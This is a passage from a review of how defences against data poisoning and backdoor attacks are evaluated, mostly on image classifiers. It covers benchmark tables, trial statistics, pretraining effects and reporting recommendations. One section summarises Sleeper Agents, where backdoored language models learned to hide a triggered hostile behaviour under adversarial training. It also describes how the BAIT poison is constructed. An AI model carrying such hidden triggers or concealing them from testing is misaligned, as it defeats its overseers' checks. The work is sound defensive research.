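Their figures on clean accuracy matter more to a developer weighing protection against its drawbacks. About 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences are reported with an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, are reported with clean accuracy. Only 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% give running times. Few discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor, although a cautious developer will meet that case most often.

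### The ranking on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 of the defences themselves. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full thousand-class ImageNet, with four types of network, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0% to 20%. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in percent, with 5% of the data poisoned. Both figures are averaged over the networks and attacks for which the defence ran. Without a defence or an attack, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

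| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's | 62.2 / 22.0 | Did not finish |
| Neural attention distillation | Repairs the network with clean images | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to one part of the network and replaces it | 53.3 / 17.9 | 14.4 / 11.0 |
| Spectral signatures | Filters the training images | 55.0 / 79.6 | 15.5 / 97.7 |
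| I-BAU | Fine-tunes against perturbations that work on many images | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| Metasift | Selects a clean part of the training data | 12.2 / 47.5 | 71.1 / 0.5 |

Neural attention distillation is among the best methods on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet its accuracy is no better than guessing. Metasift is the only one of the six defences that is usable on ImageNet, but a developer choosing by CIFAR-100 results would have rejected it because it performs worst there.

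The 50% attack success rate for neural attention distillation probably has little to do with backdoors, since it was also 50% when there was no attack. A network that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% otherwise, so such networks would average 50% if half of them gave the attacker's label.

Some of these failures might disappear with tuning. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and acknowledge that this probably understates how well several of them work. A developer who saw an accuracy of 0.1% would change the learning rate. But the developer cannot tune a defence for low attack success without triggered images, and so might not notice a setting that leaves the backdoor working.

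The experiments include neither ordinary AT nor FT-SAM, so they do not show where those two would rank. I-BAU is the method in the table most similar to AT. In the original FT-SAM comparison on CIFAR-10, I-BAU kept 88% accuracy and left attack success at 6%, far better than either result here. FT-SAM might also perform worse with default settings, because the original experiments used a much larger radius on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

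The results also depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Even with no attack, neural attention distillation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 80% to 68%, I-BAU lowered it to 40% and Metasift to 13%.

### How the amount of poison changes the result

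In the CIFAR-100 tests, as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, attack success rose from 41% to 95% with spectral signatures but fell from 27% to 18% with Trap and Replace.

Wu and colleagues found the same division in a larger set of tests, covering 12 attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four datasets and four types of network. Filters usually miss more poisoned images as the poisoning rate rises. But with ordinary fine-tuning and neural attention distillation, attack success often rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell sharply.

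They examined a clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10 to find out why. With 5% of the data poisoned, the network classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, which therefore had little to correct and hardly changed the network. With 10% poisoned, the network classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. FT-SAM's apparent gain in clean accuracy also came from tests at 10%, so fine-tuning can look better on both protection and clean accuracy in an experiment at that rate than in one at 5%.

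The effect of the poisoning rate can be abrupt. Against the same attack, none of the 500 images that anti-backdoor learning set aside as suspicious was poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all of them were when it was 10%.

Most defences in *BackdoorBench* scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB. Wu and colleagues also found that repaired networks gave triggered images their correct labels less often as the number of classes grew, from 10 in CIFAR-10 to 43 in GTSRB, 100 in CIFAR-100 and 200 in Tiny ImageNet. Part of this drop is unrelated to the repair, because their ResNet scored only 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet even after ordinary clean training.

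The same tests weaken the claim by Karim and colleagues that backdoored networks lie in sharp minima. Wu and colleagues measured curvature separately on clean and poisoned images. Most of their backdoored networks were fairly flat on clean images. On poisoned images, some were even flatter and others very sharp, depending on the trigger. Several defences made the network sharper. If high curvature appears only with certain triggers and certain data, flattening is unlikely to explain why repairs work in general.

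### Attacks that work only in one set-up

A defence can also look effective because the attack was already fragile. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 under conditions close to those in the original papers, then changed one feature at a time. None of the victim models used a defence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, from 100 trials per experiment.

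| Setting | Poison Frogs | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| SGD with random crops and flips | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Attacker's budget is 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Victim adapts a CIFAR-100 network | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's network type unknown to attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

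Random crops and flips are a normal part of image training, and with SGD they reduced the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 86% to 1%. A defence tested without them could appear to stop an attack that crops and flips would have stopped anyway. Another common practice, adapting a network trained on a different dataset, instead made the Convex Polytope attack more successful.

The poisoning rate also does not fully describe an attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, the success rate of Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%.

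They then ran several attacks under common conditions. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim retrained the last layer of a network known to the attacker, but in only 2.3% when the victim trained from scratch. Witches' Brew succeeded in 26% of trials when the victim trained from scratch. The most detailed test of poison immunity used Bullseye Polytope and retrained only the last layer. This attack is most dangerous in that setting, so the test is demanding, but it does not represent targeted poisoning in general.

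### What 20 trials can show

Each trial of a targeted attack requires training or retraining a network, so researchers run few trials. The original experiments on Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor used 30, 50 and 10 trials respectively.

Suppose a defence stops an attack in all of 20 independent trials. If the attack's true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

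p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

so a true success rate of about 14% is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence. The limit is 26% for 10 trials, 11% for 25 and 3% for 100. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a single success.

In Geiping and colleagues' last-layer comparison, the attack succeeded in none of 20 trials with activation clustering, one with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, and two with poison immunity. The upper confidence limits on the attack's success rate are 14%, 22% and 28%, respectively. The lower limit for poison immunity is about 2%, so the trials do not rule out that it protects better than activation clustering. The differences in clean accuracy are more reliable because each accuracy figure is measured on thousands of test images.

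Studies also measure backdoor success rates on thousands of images, but often with just one trained network. The result is precise for that network but doesn't show how another trained the same way would perform. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

### What the small datasets leave out

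Images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB are usually 32×32 pixels in these experiments, and those from Tiny ImageNet are 64×64. Networks for ImageNet commonly take 224×224 images. A 3×3 sticker covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02% of a 224×224 image, so the same trigger poses a different problem at each size. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224×224 image, so the same per-pixel limit allows the attacker about seven times as much ℓ2 change on the larger image.

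The more classes a dataset has, the smaller the share of it that a clean-label attack on one class can poison. An attacker who alters every image in one class poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.1% of ImageNet. Results at poisoning rates of 5% or 10% therefore have no clean-label equivalent on a thousand-class dataset unless the attacker alters images in many classes.

An attacker may be unable to control even one whole class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. Someone who controlled the largest source of dog pictures could alter 14% of that class, or 1.4% of a ten-class dataset collected this way. The availability attacks assume that the attacker controls every image, which is realistic mainly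 when owners protect their own pictures.

Researchers can also easily obtain clean images from CIFAR-10 by setting aside some of its images, which other people have already checked. A developer who scrapes the web has to find and check clean images, and these may not resemble the rest of the data. Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic in many settings and suggest using other images with a similar distribution. A defence that needs 2,500 clean images could do worse if those images differ from the training data, which the CIFAR-10 experiments do not test.

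Almost all of the experiments here use classification, too. Ye and colleagues trained a network on four tasks at once, including estimating depth and dividing a picture into regions, and existing unlearnable noise did it very little harm. A pattern that predicts an image's class is less useful for finding the edges of objects.

### Networks that start with pretrained weights

Most availability experiments train from random weights, but developers often adapt a network already trained on a large dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested poisons on networks pretrained on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the clean accuracy of their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The other columns repeat Zhu, Miao and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. All figures are percentages.

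| Training data | Ordinary training from scratch | AT from scratch, 8/255 | Ordinary fine-tuning after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.45 | 85.10 | 84.10 |
| Huang and colleagues' noise | 24.17 | 84.57 | 61.82 |
| REM | 22.94 | 85.99 | 74.46 |
| TUE | 11.25 | 84.10 | 82.72 |
| GUE | 12.04 | 84.37 | 23.17 |

Of the four poisons, TUE does the most damage when a network is trained from scratch and the least after pretraining, where it lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points. Someone who used the standard benchmark to choose noise for protecting photographs could easily choose TUE, which fails against a pretrained network. Pretraining protects a developer against TUE nearly as well as AT does, and it needs no adversarial search, but AT is much better against GUE and the noise of Huang and colleagues.

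The two studies used different training recipes, so small differences between the columns mean little. The pretrained network reached only 84.10% on clean data, ten points below the network trained from scratch, which suggests that a better recipe could raise every figure in that column. The results also vary with the network. Under GUE, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 23%, while a ResNet-50 reached 71%.

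Li and colleagues provide good evidence that the pretrained weights cause the recovery. As they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on the poisoned data fell. Their explanation is that a pretrained network already has useful features for recognising a cat, for example, and can connect these to the label instead of relying on the noise.

They also designed BAIT, a poison that takes pretraining into account and uses a separate noise pattern for each class. One step trains a substitute network on images carrying the noise for their own class. The next step puts the noise for a different class on each image and adjusts it until the network assigns the image to that class. If the network classifies a cat with "ship" noise as a ship, the noise has overridden what the network had learned about cats. BAIT reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 14% and 22% on four pretrained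 networks. Pretraining therefore reverses some results for older poisons but is not a dependable defence against an attacker who expects it.

### Evidence from language models

In the best-known test of adversarial training on a backdoored language model, the backdoor survived. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to answer with a hostile phrase when a particular marker appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. They then searched for other prompts that produced the phrase and trained the models to answer these properly. The models became better at distinguishing the real marker from other prompts, which made the hostile behaviour harder to find by testing.

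This version of AT changes whole prompts rather than pixel values, but the result fits the pattern for image triggers. AT removes a backdoor most reliably when its search can reproduce or disrupt the trigger, and here the search did not find it. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves and controlled all of the training, so their experiment resembles an attack by a malicious supplier more than one by someone who poisons a few web pages.

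Perturbing a model's internal activations avoids the need to guess the prompt. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model on a small clean dataset under these adversarial perturbations and penalise abrupt changes from one layer to the next. They report much lower attack success on several models without knowing the trigger. Because the method combines AT with this penalty, its success is not evidence for AT alone. AT also added very little in Bal and colleagues' 2025 test of a language model with wrong labels.

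There is even less evidence on SAM as a defence. Chang and colleagues used it in 2026 only to strengthen their attack on code models.

Comparisons are no easier outside image classification. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) examined backdoors in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Published experiments differed in the number of attackers, how often they took part and how the data varied between devices, and some contained programming errors. When Dao and colleagues corrected an error in the code for an attack called A3FL, it became much less effective.

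### What a fair comparison would report

A comparison must at least measure clean accuracy with and without the defence, on both poisoned and unpoisoned training data. Readers can then separate the accuracy lost to the defence when there is no attack from the damage the poison still does when the defence is used. Tao and colleagues' 2021 results for adversarial training allow this separation.

Abad and colleagues recommend repeated runs, equal tuning for every defence, running times and a test against an attacker who knows the defence. Together with the other experiments, this suggests that a comparison should report at least:

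- clean accuracy in all four conditions, plus attack success with and without the defence for targeted poisoning and backdoors;
- the number of poisoned images, their share of the whole dataset and their share of the target class;
- the attacker's and defender's budgets, the network, its starting weights and any ordinary data augmentation;
- the clean images and other resources that the defender has, with a simple baseline that uses the same resources, such as adapting a trusted network to the clean images alone;
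- how the researchers chose the defence's settings, and whether a developer without triggered images could have chosen them;
- the number of independent training runs or targeted trials, with a confidence interval;
- results against an adaptive attack;
- results on at least one dataset with larger images and many classes, and on a second type of network;
- computing time, compared with ordinary training on the same hardware.
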